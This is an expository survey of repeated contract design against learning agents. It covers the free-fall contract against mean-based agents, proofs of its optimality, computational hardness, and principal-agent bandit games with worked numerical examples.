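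Guruganesh and colleagues found the best plan for projects that can only succeed or fail. The principal should offer one fixed contract for part of the rounds and then pay nothing, which is the free-fall contract used earlier as an example of swap regret. Before this, the only setting with a comparable solution was the repeated auction, where a seller can extract the buyer's entire value. The contract plan is much simpler than the auction plan, which alternates ordinary auctions with enormous charges and which later researchers described as not meant to guide practice.

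### The running example step by step

Suppose the principal offers a share just above 2/3 for the first 600,000 of 1.2 million rounds and nothing after that. The table gives the total payoff that each action would have earned up to a given round, treating the share as exactly 2/3.

| Rounds played | Share on offer | Total of action 1 | Total of action 2 | Total of action 3 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
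| 300,000 | 2/3 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | action 3 |
| 600,000 | 2/3 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | action 3 |
| 750,000 | 0 | 0 | 75,000 | 25,000 | action 2 |
| 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | −50,000 | action 2 |
| 1,200,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200,000 | action 2 |

The sliver keeps action 3's total the highest while the principal pays. Soon after she stops, action 3's total falls below action 2's, which takes all of the remaining 600,000 rounds to fall to action 1's. The agent therefore never switches to action 1, which is doing nothing.

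The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half. In the second half, the project succeeds half the time and she keeps the whole reward, so she earns 1/2 per round. Her average is 5/12, which is 25% more than $R^*$.

The principal's extra profit comes from the 1/6 per round that limited liability forces her to leave with the agent when she wants action 3. The agent keeps this amount under a static contract, but under the free-fall contract the agent loses all of it through unpaid effort in the second half. The principal therefore collects all the welfare the agent's actions produce, which is 1/2 per round in the first half and 1/3 per round in the second.

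These figures describe the limit of many rounds. For a finite example, suppose the share is 0.7 and the agent is mean-based with $\gamma = 0.001$, so the agent reliably avoids an action only once that action's total trails another's by 1,200. Action 3 needs 72,000 rounds to build that lead over action 2. At the halfway point, action 3 leads by 10,000. This lead takes another 30,000 rounds to disappear, and for most of that time the agent makes the large effort unpaid. At the end, action 2 is still 10,000 ahead of action 1. Even if the agent makes the worst choice for the principal whenever the totals are within 1,200 of each other, the principal averages about 0.40.

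The principal doesn't need to know what the agent is doing to carry out the free-fall plan. Guruganesh and colleagues call a principal *oblivious* if she fixes the whole sequence of contracts in advance, and an oblivious principal can carry out the plan as well as one who reacts to events.

### The agent's state is the average contract so far

To show that no other plan does better, we need a way to compare all possible sequences of contracts. Deng and colleagues did this using optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system whose current state depends on past inputs. If the agent is mean-based, its next action depends almost entirely on the total payoffs of its $N$ actions. These $N$ numbers are the state, and the other player's moves raise or lower them. A good plan may give up some payoff now to reach a state where the agent will behave more profitably later.

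In a contract problem with linear contracts, a single number is enough. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the average share that the principal has offered over the first $t$ rounds. The total of action $i$ is then

$$\sigma_{i,t} = t\,\bigl(\bar\alpha_t R_i - c_i\bigr)$$

The bracket is the payoff of action $i$ for a one-shot agent facing the share $\bar\alpha_t$. So a mean-based agent behaves as a rational agent would if the current contract were the average of all past contracts. In the example, the average share stays at 2/3 until $T/2$ and then falls, reaching 4/9 after three quarters of the rounds and 1/3 at the end. Action 2 is the best response to shares between 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent takes it.

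Guruganesh and colleagues use this to replace the rounds with continuous time. A plan becomes a list of *segments*, each with a share $\alpha^k$, a duration $\tau^k$ and an action $a^k$. The list is valid if each $a^k$ is a best response to the average share so far at the start and end of segment $k$. The first segment has no past, so only its end counts. The average moves steadily between these two values, and the shares for which an action is best form an interval, so the action is also a best response throughout the segment. The principal's payoff is the average of $(1-\alpha^k)R_{a^k}$, weighted by duration. The *best dynamic value* $D^*$ is the highest payoff that valid plans can reach or approach.

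The reduction holds in both directions. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, an oblivious principal can secure at least $D^* - \varepsilon$ per round in the long run against every mean-based algorithm. She offers each contract of a nearly optimal plan for the corresponding share of the $T$ rounds. In the interior of a segment, the intended action leads the others by an amount proportional to $T$, and once $T is large enough, this lead exceeds the $\gamma T$ required by the definition of mean-based. Where a plan runs along a breakpoint, with two actions tied, she inserts short extra segments to put the action she wants ahead, as the sliver above 2/3 does in the example.

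No principal can guarantee more than $D^* + \varepsilon$ per round against all mean-based agents, even if she adapts her contracts to what she observes. The proof constructs an agent that looks at the actions whose total payoffs so far are within $\sqrt{T}$ of the highest, and picks the one that is worst for the principal under her next contract. This agent has to anticipate that contract, so $D^*$ is best understood as the most she can guarantee when she knows only that the agent is mean-based. If the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, the upper limit also requires that an adaptive principal not randomise, because otherwise the agent could not predict her contracts.

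### Why a free fall is the best linear plan

Guruganesh and colleagues prove the result by starting with any valid plan made up of linear contracts. They change it in small steps, none of which lowers the principal's payoff, until only a free-fall contract is left.

The average share can't jump, and the actions are arranged along it in order of reward. An agent that goes from action 3 to action 1 must therefore pass through action 2. From one segment to the next, the action changes by at most one place.

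Next, if the agent takes the same action in two consecutive segments, the principal can merge them and offer the average share throughout. Suppose she offers the whole reward for the first quarter of the rounds and a share of 1/3 for the second quarter. The average share never drops below 2/3, so action 3 remains a best response, and she earns nothing in the first quarter and 2/3 in the second. If she instead offers 2/3 in both quarters, she earns 1/3 in each, which gives the same total. The average share at the halfway point is also the same, so the rest of the plan can continue as before. This step works in any game because both parties' payoffs are linear in the contract.

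A segment may also run along a breakpoint, so that the agent is indifferent between actions $i$ and $i+1$ the whole time. The principal then wants the agent to take the higher action. Her gain per round from the switch is

$$(1-\alpha)\,(R_{i+1} - R_i)$$

which is never negative as long as the share is at most 1. She can bring about the switch with an arbitrarily small extra payment. A principal might conceivably want to offer more than the whole reward early on and make up for it later, but a modified version of this step shows that she never gains by doing so.

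It follows that the agent's actions only need to descend. Suppose neither of the last two steps applies to a plan any more, and consider the first time the agent moves up, say from action 2 to action 3. The average share must then be at the breakpoint between them, 2/3. If the agent has taken action 2 since the beginning, the share has been 2/3 since the beginning. If it took another action before action 2, that must have been action 3, since it has only moved down until now. The average was then 2/3 both when the agent switched to action 2 and when it switched back. Because the average moves in only one direction within a segment, it stayed at 2/3 throughout. Either way, the agent is indifferent between the two actions for the whole segment, and the principal could improve the plan by having it take action 3 instead. This contradicts the assumption that neither step applies.

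What remains is a plan on which the agent moves down one action at a time, perhaps with some pay along the way. The final step moves that pay to the start. Consider a principal who lets the agent down gently. She offers 2/3 for the first quarter of the rounds and 2/9 for the other three quarters. The average share ends at 1/3, the agent takes action 3 and then action 2, and she earns

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac79\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac38$$

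This payoff is already more than $R^*$. Suppose the principal now changes how she pays over the three quarters, offering 2/3 for the first third of that period and nothing for the rest. She pays the same in total, and the average still ends at 1/3. But while she offers 2/3, the average stays at the breakpoint, so she can get action 3 instead of action 2. She gains an extra 1/6 per round for a quarter of all rounds, which raises her payoff by 1/24, to 5/12. She now offers 2/3 for half of the rounds and nothing for the other half, which is the free-fall contract.

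The same operation works for any segment after the first in which the principal pays. She splits the segment into a part that holds the average at the breakpoint above and a part with no pay, moves the first part up to the higher action, and merges it with the previous segment. Repeating this, starting from the last paid segment, leaves pay only in the first segment. In effect, each payment during the descent delays it, and she does best to pay for that delay while the agent is taking its most productive action.

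### Finding the best free-fall contract

Under the theorem, the principal still has to choose the starting share and the average share at which to finish. The principal can restrict both to breakpoints. If the starting share is above the breakpoint for the first action, the agent keeps taking that action for a while after the pay stops. Merging this unpaid stretch with the paid one gives a plan that starts exactly at the breakpoint and earns the principal the same amount.

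Suppose the agent is taking action $i$ without pay, so the principal collects $R_i$ each round. Each further round raises her average payoff so far if $R_i$ is above it and lowers it if $R_i$ is below. This holds until the agent moves to the next action, so the principal should either go through the whole phase in which the agent takes action $i$ or not enter it.

The principal should end the relationship when the agent's next action would bring her less than her average payoff so far. In the running example, her average is 1/3 when she stops paying. Action 2 brings her 1/2 without pay, so she lets the agent move to it, which raises her average to 5/12. Action 1 would bring her nothing, so she should end the relationship before the agent moves to it.

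Write $b_i$ for the breakpoint $\alpha_{i-1,i}$ at which action $i$ begins. A free fall that starts at $b_s$ and finishes at $b_e$ has to pay for a fraction $b_e/b_s$ of the rounds, because the average share must come out at $b_e$. The agent leaves action $i$ when the average reaches $b_i$, at a fraction $b_e/b_i$ of the way through. The principal's payoff per round is therefore

$$\frac{b_e}{b_s}\,(1-b_s)\,R_s \;+\; \sum_{i=e}^{s-1} b_e\left(\frac{1}{b_i}-\frac{1}{b_{i+1}}\right)R_i$$

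The algorithm computes this for every pair of breakpoints with $e \le s$ and picks the largest. If $e = s$, the principal pays in every round, and the plan is a static contract. With $n$ actions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a problem with 100 actions needs only 4,950 evaluations. The running example needs three:

| Start | Finish | Fraction of rounds with pay | Principal's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
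| 1/3 | 1/3 | all | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | all | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 |

So $D^*$ is 5/12. If the principal stops paying after 40 per cent of the rounds instead of 50, the agent gives up after 80 per cent of them, and the principal's payoff falls back to 1/3. She has to know the number of rounds to stop at the right time.

A free fall doesn't always help. Suppose the small effort succeeds only a quarter of the time and costs 1/20, while everything else in the example stays the same. The breakpoints are then 1/5 and 3/5, and the best static contract offers 3/5 and earns 0.4 per round. A free fall from 3/5 to 1/5 would pay the agent for only the first third of the rounds, but it would earn an average of just 0.3. In the unpaid rounds the agent makes the small effort, which brings in 0.25 per round, less than the 0.4 the principal earned by paying for the large effort. Here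 $D^*$ equals $R^*$, and the classical contract is the best linear plan even against a mean-based agent.

In other problems the gain is far larger than a quarter. Guruganesh and colleagues construct a family in which the reward roughly doubles from each action to the next, while every breakpoint earns the principal about the same. If the rewards are shifted so that doing nothing brings nothing, action $i$ brings $2^i - 2$ and has its breakpoint at a share of $1 - 2^{-i}$. No static contract earns as much as 1. With ten actions, the pair test gives a free fall from action 10 to action 3, in which the principal pays during about 88 per cent of the rounds and earns 3.87. The lower actions are still very productive, and the agent passes through many of them in the short time after the pay stops. The ratio of $D^*$ to $R^*$ grows in proportion to the number of actions.

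### Contracts rescaled by one number

When a project has more than two possible outcomes, a linear contract may no longer be the best choice, even for a single round. Guruganesh and colleagues extend the theorem to a principal who picks any contract, with payments $t_j$, and then varies it over time only by multiplying all the payments by the same number. For example, a firm might set a table of bonuses and later change them all by the same percentage. Among all such plans, a free-fall contract is again the best.

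The average contract is still described by one number, so the agent still moves through its actions one at a time, in the order the growing multiplier makes them attractive. But the rule about ties fails. A higher action always brings the principal more under a linear contract, whereas the payments in an arbitrary contract may lead the agent towards an action that costs the principal more in bonuses than it adds in rewards. The principal may then prefer the lower action at a breakpoint.

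The proof gets around this with an averaging argument, which we can follow on the plan that paid 2/3 for a quarter of the rounds and 2/9 afterwards. Rearrange the second part so that the unpaid rounds come first. The principal offers 2/3 for a quarter of the rounds, nothing for the next quarter, and then 1/3 for the last half, which holds the average at the lower breakpoint. The agent's actions and her payoff of 3/8 are unchanged. Now compare two simpler plans that arrive at the same average share:

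- offer 1/3 the whole time, which earns 1/3;
- drop the last half and stretch the rest to fill the time, which means offering 2/3 for half of the rounds and nothing for the other half, and earns 5/12.

The original payoff of 3/8 is halfway between these, so one of the two simpler plans must be at least as good as the original. Stretching a plan doesn't change the average share, which depends only on the plan's proportions. Both plans end in the same state, so anything that came afterwards could continue as before. The argument does not depend on which of two tied actions the principal prefers.

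Repeating this step removes every segment in which the average stands still in the middle of a plan. The agent then never returns to an action it has just left, because that would require the average to stay at one breakpoint in the meantime. In the remaining plans, the actions either only rise or only fall. A rising plan is never better than a static contract. Its payoff is an average of what the last contract would earn if the principal offered it throughout and what the earlier part would earn alone, so keeping the better of the two and repeating eventually leaves a single contract. A falling plan reduces to a free fall, as in the example.

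The theorem takes the original bonus table as given, so it doesn't establish which table the principal should rescale, or whether she would do better to change the table itself halfway through.

### Where free fall is no longer optimal

The principal can sometimes earn more from another dynamic contract than from the best free-fall contract. Guruganesh and colleagues searched a large collection of problems by computer and found one with four actions and four outcomes, where the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 1.6 and 2 to the principal. The best free-fall contract for this problem earns her at most 0.753 per round, while another dynamic contract earns at least 0.764.

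| | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.6 | Chance of 2 | Average reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Action 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Action 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.78 |

The best static contract pays 8/7 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. The agent takes action 3 and earns zero, so the principal gets all the welfare from that action and $R^*$ is 0.75. She can do better only if the agent takes action 4 some of the time, which is expensive to induce in a single round. Action 4 reaches the top outcome less often than action 3, so she must also pay for the outcome worth 1, and the cheapest contract that induces action 4 leaves the agent earning about 0.126.

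As in the running example, the principal can recover this surplus later. The cheapest contract for action 4 pays 18/19 for the outcome worth 1 and 26/19 for the outcome worth 2. Suppose she offers it for 19/39 of the rounds, a little under half. Under this contract the agent is indifferent between actions 2, 3 and 4, and a small adjustment makes it choose action 4. If the principal then stopped paying, the agent would switch directly to action 2, because that action loses the least per round of the three. Its welfare is only 0.60.

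Instead, she switches to a payment of 4/5 for the top outcome alone. Action 3 reaches that outcome 25 percentage points more often than action 2, so taking it earns the agent an extra 0.2 in expected payment, which just covers the difference in cost. Actions 2 and 3 now both lose 0.12 per round, and with another small adjustment the agent takes action 3 until the end, when its total reaches zero.

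| | Fraction of rounds | The agent takes | Principal's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 18/19 for the outcome worth 1 and 26/19 for the outcome worth 2 | 19/39 | action 4 | 0.654 |
| Pay 4/5 for the outcome worth 2 | 20/39 | action 3 | 0.870 |
| Average | | | 0.7646 |

A free-fall contract can also take the agent from action 4 to action 3, but it has to set up the incentives for the whole descent before the pay stops. After that, action 2 loses 0.2 less per round than action 3, so action 3 needs a large head start over action 2. One such contract pays 6 for the outcome worth 1 and 14 for the outcome worth 2 during the first thirteenth of the rounds. The principal loses about 4 in each of those rounds and then gets action 3 without paying. Her average is 0.7523 per round, barely more than she earns from the static contract.

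The difference between 0.753 and 0.764 is small, but this problem leaves little room for a larger one. A mean-based agent does at least as well in the long run as if it had done nothing, so the principal can't earn more than the highest welfare, 0.78. The free-fall contract covers about 8 per cent of the distance from 0.75 to 0.78, and the other contract covers nearly half. We can't infer from a single problem found by search how often this happens or how much a principal typically loses by sticking to a free fall.

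### The linear program behind the comparison

A computer can find the best plan if someone tells it in advance which actions the agent will take, and in what order. The unknowns are then the duration of each segment and the payments in it. The requirements are that

- no duration or payment is negative;
- the durations add up to 1;
- the action in each segment has the highest total, or ties for it, when the segment begins and when it ends.

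The totals depend on durations multiplied by payments, so the problem is nonlinear if those are the unknowns. Everything, including the principal's payoff, becomes linear if the unknowns are instead the durations and the *total* amount paid for each outcome in each segment. The resulting linear program grows only moderately with the number of segments.

For free-fall contracts, Guruganesh and colleagues add the condition that all payments after the first segment are zero. Each action's total payoff then falls by its cost every round, so the agent can only switch to cheaper actions. The set of actions included therefore determines their order, which leaves at most $2^n$ sequences. With four actions, there are at most 16 linear programs, and solving them all proves that no free-fall contract earns more than 0.753.

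For the other side of the comparison, they took the sequence of actions the agent follows under the best free-fall contract and solved the linear program again without the extra condition. The result, 0.764, is only a lower bound on $D^*$, because a different sequence might do better.

Nobody knows how long the best sequence can be. With linear contracts, the average contract moves along a line, so the agent can only go up or down. With several outcomes, it moves through a space of several dimensions, where one action's region may border many others and the agent might profitably return to the same action many times. With four actions, there are 78,732 possible sequences of ten segments without an immediate repeat, and longer sequences may be better. A computer could approach $D^*$ from below by checking longer and longer sequences, but without a limit on the length, there would be no way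 to tell how close it had come. Guruganesh and colleagues therefore leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for general contracts, and even whether $D^*$ can be computed at all.

### Later work on computing the best plan

Progress since then has come mostly from the study of general games, and the results are discouraging. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) consider an *optimizer* who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule, and must plan a sequence of moves for $T$ rounds. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within $cT$ of the best sequence's payoff, where $c$ is a fixed positive constant, so the loss per round does not vanish in long games. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) had shown the same for multiplicative weights when the optimizer must choose one move per round. The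 new result covers mean-based learners in general, provided that $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough, and holds even if the optimizer may mix several moves in each round.

The proof turns the independent set problem, which is known to be hard, into a game. The problem is to find the largest possible set of points in a graph with no two joined by a line. It is NP-hard even to distinguish graphs with a large independent set from graphs whose largest independent set is 128 times smaller. In the game, each point corresponds to an investment that the optimizer must first prepare and can then harvest for reward. The learner has extra actions that become attractive when the optimizer prepares two joined points, and these limit the reward. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal whether the graph has a large independent set.

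This doesn't settle the question for contracts, because the hard games have arbitrary payoffs. In a contract, the principal pays whatever the agent receives, so their two payoffs always add up to the welfare of the agent's action. That structure might make planning easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an optimizer can get within the learner's regret of the best plan by making the best move against the learner's current behaviour in each round. Contracts fall between zero-sum games and games with arbitrary payoffs.

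In the hard games, the number of actions also grows with the number of rounds. The result therefore provides little evidence about a contract problem with four actions, where the difficulty is that the length of the best sequence is unknown. Conversely, a method that works for any fixed number of actions could still become impractically slow as that number increases.

Some special cases are easier. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) describes a class of games in which an optimizer can steer a learner that uses gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the learner's mix of actions slightly toward higher payoff. In the simplest of these games, the optimizer's reward depends only on what the learner does, so steering doesn't reduce it. A principal has to steer with her own money, so her problem doesn't fit this simplest case.

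Computing $D^*$ for contracts with several outcomes still appears to be an open problem. The principal can pick a bonus table and find the best free fall for it, or guess a sequence of actions and solve one linear program. Either way, she would know the payoff of the resulting plan but not how much more she could have earned.

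## The case for a principal that learns alongside the agent

The principal has to know the breakpoints to offer the best static contract or the best free fall, and the breakpoints depend on the agent's costs. Even a modest error about those costs can substantially reduce her revenue. Suppose the principal in the running example believes the large effort costs the agent 0.4, when it costs 0.5. She calculates a breakpoint of about 0.47 instead of 0.67 and offers that share, expecting success to be guaranteed and to keep 53 per cent of its value. The agent takes action 2 instead, and she earns about 0.27 per round, which is less than $R^*$.

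In some models, the principal's main problem is that she starts without knowing what the agent wants, and often without knowing what its actions are worth to her. She has to find out by paying the agent and watching how it responds. In much of this work she can see the agent's action, so she can pay for the action itself instead of its outcome.

### Bonuses on visible actions

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, introduced the setting that later papers call a *principal-agent bandit game*. One of their examples is a healthcare provider that pays patients to keep taking statins. The provider can often see whether a patient takes the medicine, but not how much the patient minds taking it. Each round has three steps:

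1. The principal posts a bonus on each of the agent's $K$ actions, or *arms*. Many of the bonuses may be zero.
2. The agent picks an arm and gets its own reward from that arm plus the bonus.
3. The principal sees which arm the agent picked, collects her own reward from it and pays the bonus. She never sees the agent's reward.

Let $s_a$ be the agent's average reward from arm $a$ and $\theta_a$ the principal's. If the agent knows its averages, the smallest bonus that moves it to arm $a$ is the difference between its favourite arm and $a$:

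$$m_a = \max_b s_b - s_a$$

A slightly larger bonus breaks the tie. The principal then keeps $\theta_a - m_a$ per round, and she wants the arm that maximizes this amount. In the running example, the agent's reward from an action is the negative of its cost, so the smallest bonus equals the cost.

| | Agent's own reward | Principal's reward | Smallest bonus | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
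| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Action 3 | −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The principal can earn 1/2 per round here, more than both $R^*$ (1/3) and $D^*$ (5/12). A bonus on the action only has to cover its cost, so she no longer has to leave the agent an extra 1/6 to get action 3. Papers on bandit games measure the principal's *regret* as her shortfall from this higher payoff, so a small regret there is a stronger result than a payoff close to $R^*$.

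### Searching for the smallest bonus

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) splits the principal's problem in two. She first finds the smallest bonus needed to make the agent choose each arm, then learns which arm is worth its bonus. The agent knows its own reward from each arm, a fixed number between 0 and 1, and in each round it takes the arm with the highest sum of reward and bonus. The principal's own rewards are random, and she knows neither their averages nor the agent's rewards.

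The principal finds each bonus by binary search. For action 2 in the running example, she offers 1/2 and the agent accepts, so the smallest bonus is at most 1/2. The agent also accepts 1/4, refuses 1/8 and accepts 3/16, so the smallest bonus is between 1/8 and 3/16. Each offer halves the range. With a million rounds, 20 offers shrink it to less than one millionth, and she adds another millionth to avoid a tie. The search takes 60 rounds for three arms, and afterwards she overpays by at most two millionths per round, or 2 in total.

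From then on, she can get the agent to choose any arm by paying a known bonus. She runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on her net rewards, which are what each arm brings her minus its bonus. Scheid and colleagues use UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and an allowance for uncertainty. The principal's regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, and it grows only like $\log T$ if the best arm is clearly ahead of the others. For the running example, the bound with constants included is about 4,600 over a million rounds, less than one per cent of the 500,000 that a fully informed principal would earn.

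No algorithm can do much better. Even a principal who knew the smallest bonus needed for each arm would still have to learn which arm is best for her, and the standard bandit lower bounds apply to that task. Learning the agent's preferences adds only about $K \log T$ to her regret, because the agent's choices contain no noise and a single refusal shows that a bonus is too small.

Scheid and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with five arms, over 10,000 rounds and 100 runs.

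| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Principal's average reward | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Principal keeps after the smallest bonus | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

The principal would earn 0.24 without a bonus, because the agent would take arm 2, but she can earn 0.62 by offering a bonus of 0.26 on arm 3. The search takes 70 of the 10,000 rounds, and her regret is nearly equal to that of a principal who knows the agent's rewards from the start. This confirms that the search adds little regret, but only for one problem and an agent that follows the model exactly.

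The comparison also included the earlier method of Dogan and colleagues. Their principal posts bonuses on all the arms at once. When the agent picks an arm, the principal infers that the agent's reward plus bonus there is at least as high as on every other arm. A linear program then finds agent rewards that satisfy the inequalities from all the choices so far. The principal mostly uses the bonuses that look best under these estimates and occasionally tries others, a policy known as *ε-greedy*. Its proven regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, but it did worse in the simulation. Scheid and colleagues tried twelve amounts of exploration. The principal sometimes settled permanently on the wrong arm when she explored too little, and she wasted rounds when she explored too much.

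In many applications, the available arms change from round to round. Scheid and colleagues also treat this case, describing each arm by $d$ numbers and assuming that both parties' average rewards are linear functions of them. The principal now has to learn the $d$ weights behind the agent's rewards. She offers a bonus of 3 on one arm and slightly more than 3 on another, which is enough to keep the agent from choosing any other arm. From the agent's choice between the two, she learns which side of a dividing line its weights lie on. She makes such offers only when she is still unsure about the arms currently available, which happens at most $192\,d\log(dT)$ times. Her total regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$. Scheid and colleagues did not simulate this version because the search is tedious to implement.

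The guarantees also require an honest agent, meaning one that never refuses a bonus to get a larger one later. In the running example, an agent that understood the search could refuse any bonus below 1/2 for action 2 and any bonus below 1 for action 3. The principal would conclude that no arm earns her anything, and the agent could keep the entire welfare. Scheid and colleagues consider their model most realistic when each agent meets the principal only once.

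### An agent that is still learning its own rewards

A patient who has just started a treatment, or a shopper who is new to a website, does not yet know which option is best. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) let the agent run its own bandit algorithm. They assume that the algorithm's probability of choosing the wrong arm shrinks over time, without specifying the algorithm, and show that a simple ε-greedy agent meets this condition. The principal's regret per round still tends to zero, but slowly. Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, put the total regret at order $T^{11/12}$, ignoring logarithms. If the constant is one, that averages about 0.32 per round over a million rounds, which is large when rewards range from 0 to 1.

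Liu and Ratliff also point out that this agent knows more than a learner should, because whenever it isn't exploring, it picks the arm that is truly best, given the bonuses. An agent could behave this way without knowing its average rewards only if it and the principal coordinated their algorithms.

Their own agent goes by what it has experienced. It keeps a running average $\hat\mu_a(t)$ of its past rewards from each arm, not counting bonuses, and picks the arm with the highest

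$$\hat\mu_a(t) + \text{bonus on } a \text{ in round } t$$

This sum excludes old bonuses, so the agent stops responding to a bonus as soon as it disappears, and the principal gains nothing from a free fall. But the smallest bonus now changes with the agent's averages, which the principal can't see.

An agent has two arms, each with a reward of 0 or 1. It has tried arm 1 three times and succeeded twice, and tried arm 2 four times and succeeded once. To move it to arm 2, the principal must offer a bonus of $2/3 - 1/4$, or about 0.42. She starts a binary search for this bonus.

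| Round | Average on arm 1 | Average on arm 2 | Bonus needed on arm 2 | Bonus offered | Agent plays | Agent's reward | Principal's range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | arm 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | arm 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 0.55 | | | | |

The agent accepted a bonus of 0.50 in the first round, so an ordinary search never tries anything higher again. By the third round, however, the agent needs a bonus of 0.55. If the agent's averages stay about where they are, the search will converge on 0.50, and the agent will refuse that bonus when the principal starts to use it.

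### How the principal keeps up with moving averages

Liu and Ratliff add a check to the search. Each time the agent refuses an offer, the principal immediately repeats the last bonus that worked. In the example, she would offer 0.50 again in the third round, and the agent would refuse, which shows that the bonus needed has moved out of the range she is searching. She then stops searching and adds a margin to the last bonus that worked.

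The principal can calculate how large the margin has to be. Since that bonus last worked, the agent has played three rounds that could have changed its averages, one on the arm she wants and two on other arms. If the agent has played an arm $N$ times, one more reward moves that arm's average by at most about $1/N$. So she adds $1/N$ for the arm she wants and $2/N$ for the least-played arm, using each arm's own count. This margin is too large to be useful when the counts are as low as four or five, but it is only about 0.003 when each arm has been played a thousand times.

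The margin shrinks only if the agent has played *every* arm many times, including arms that are bad for the principal. Standard elimination algorithms drop a bad arm for good, but here the agent might still have a high, unreliable average for that arm, and the bonus for any other arm has to beat it. The principal therefore has to keep paying the agent to play bad arms occasionally. If the agent plays a bad arm about $\sqrt{T}$ times, each reward moves its average by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the resulting overpayment adds up to about $\sqrt{T}$. The principal loses a similar amount in the rounds spent on the bad arm.

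The full procedure works in phases, each about four times as long as the last. In each phase, the principal

- pays for some rounds on every arm that she has already ruled out;
- searches for the smallest bonus on each remaining arm, adds a safety margin for later changes in the averages, and pays for a long run of rounds on that arm;
- tests whether she can rule out any of the remaining arms.

The principal wants the arm with the highest sum of her average reward and the agent's, but she knows only her own average. Liu and Ratliff have her offer a bonus on each arm she hasn't ruled out, equal to 1 plus her average reward from that arm. The 1 ensures that the agent picks one of these arms. Since the agent adds its own average reward to the bonus, it picks the arm with the highest sum. To test an arm, she adds a small extra bonus to it. If the agent still prefers another arm, the tested arm's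 sum must be lower than the other's by more than the extra bonus, so she rules it out.

When the agent never explores, the principal's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$, close to the lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}$. Her regret therefore grows only slightly faster with an agent that is still learning than with one that knows its rewards. However, she loses the $\log T$ guarantee for easy problems because she keeps paying for bad arms. Whether another method could restore it is an open question.

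However, the constants are large. In Liu and Ratliff's formulas, the safety margin is 1/4 in the second phase and halves in each later phase. If two arms stay in contention for a million rounds, the principal reaches only the fifth phase. Her margins alone cost her more than 0.06 per round, about sixty times the 0.001 per round that a regret of exactly $\sqrt{T}$ would give.

### Agents that sometimes ignore the bonus

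Liu and Ratliff then let the agent explore. In round $t$, it may ignore its averages and play any arm, with probability at most $c_0\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$ for some constant $c_0$ that the principal knows. If $c_0$ is 1, this probability falls to 0.4 per cent by the millionth round, and the agent explores in at most about 7,000 of the million rounds.

A single exploratory move by the agent can ruin a binary search, because the principal will mistake it for a refusal. She therefore repeats every search a number of times proportional to $\log T$, so that the agent very probably doesn't explore during at least one of them. She doesn't know which search that was, so she sorts the resulting bonuses and tries them from the smallest up, moving on whenever the agent refuses too often. To rule out arms, she repeats each test and uses the majority result. She also needs larger safety margins and more rounds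 on bad arms, which raises her regret to order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The table compares the rates in $T$ for the different agents, leaving out logarithms, constants and the number of arms.

| How the agent chooses | Source | Principal's regret | Per round, over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its rewards, never explores | Scheid and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.001 |
| True averages, sometimes explores | Dogan and colleagues | $T^{11/12}$ | 0.32 |
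| True averages, sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.001 |
| Running averages, never explores | Liu and Ratliff | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.001 |
| Running averages, sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |

Liu and Ratliff also study linear rewards for an agent that chooses actions using its running estimates and never explores. In this setting, the principal's regret is of order $d^{4/3}T^{2/3}$. They don't know whether either of their $T^{2/3}$ rates is the best possible.

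An agent that chooses arms by their running average rewards learns, but it is not a no-regret learner. Liu and Ratliff show this with two arms that pay the agent 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the agent initially estimates the better arm's reward at 0, tries the worse arm first, and gets 1. Its average for the worse arm will always stay above 0, so unless a bonus makes the better arm worth trying, it never tries it and loses 0.8 per round on average. Exploration may not help, because the model does not require the agent to explore usefully.

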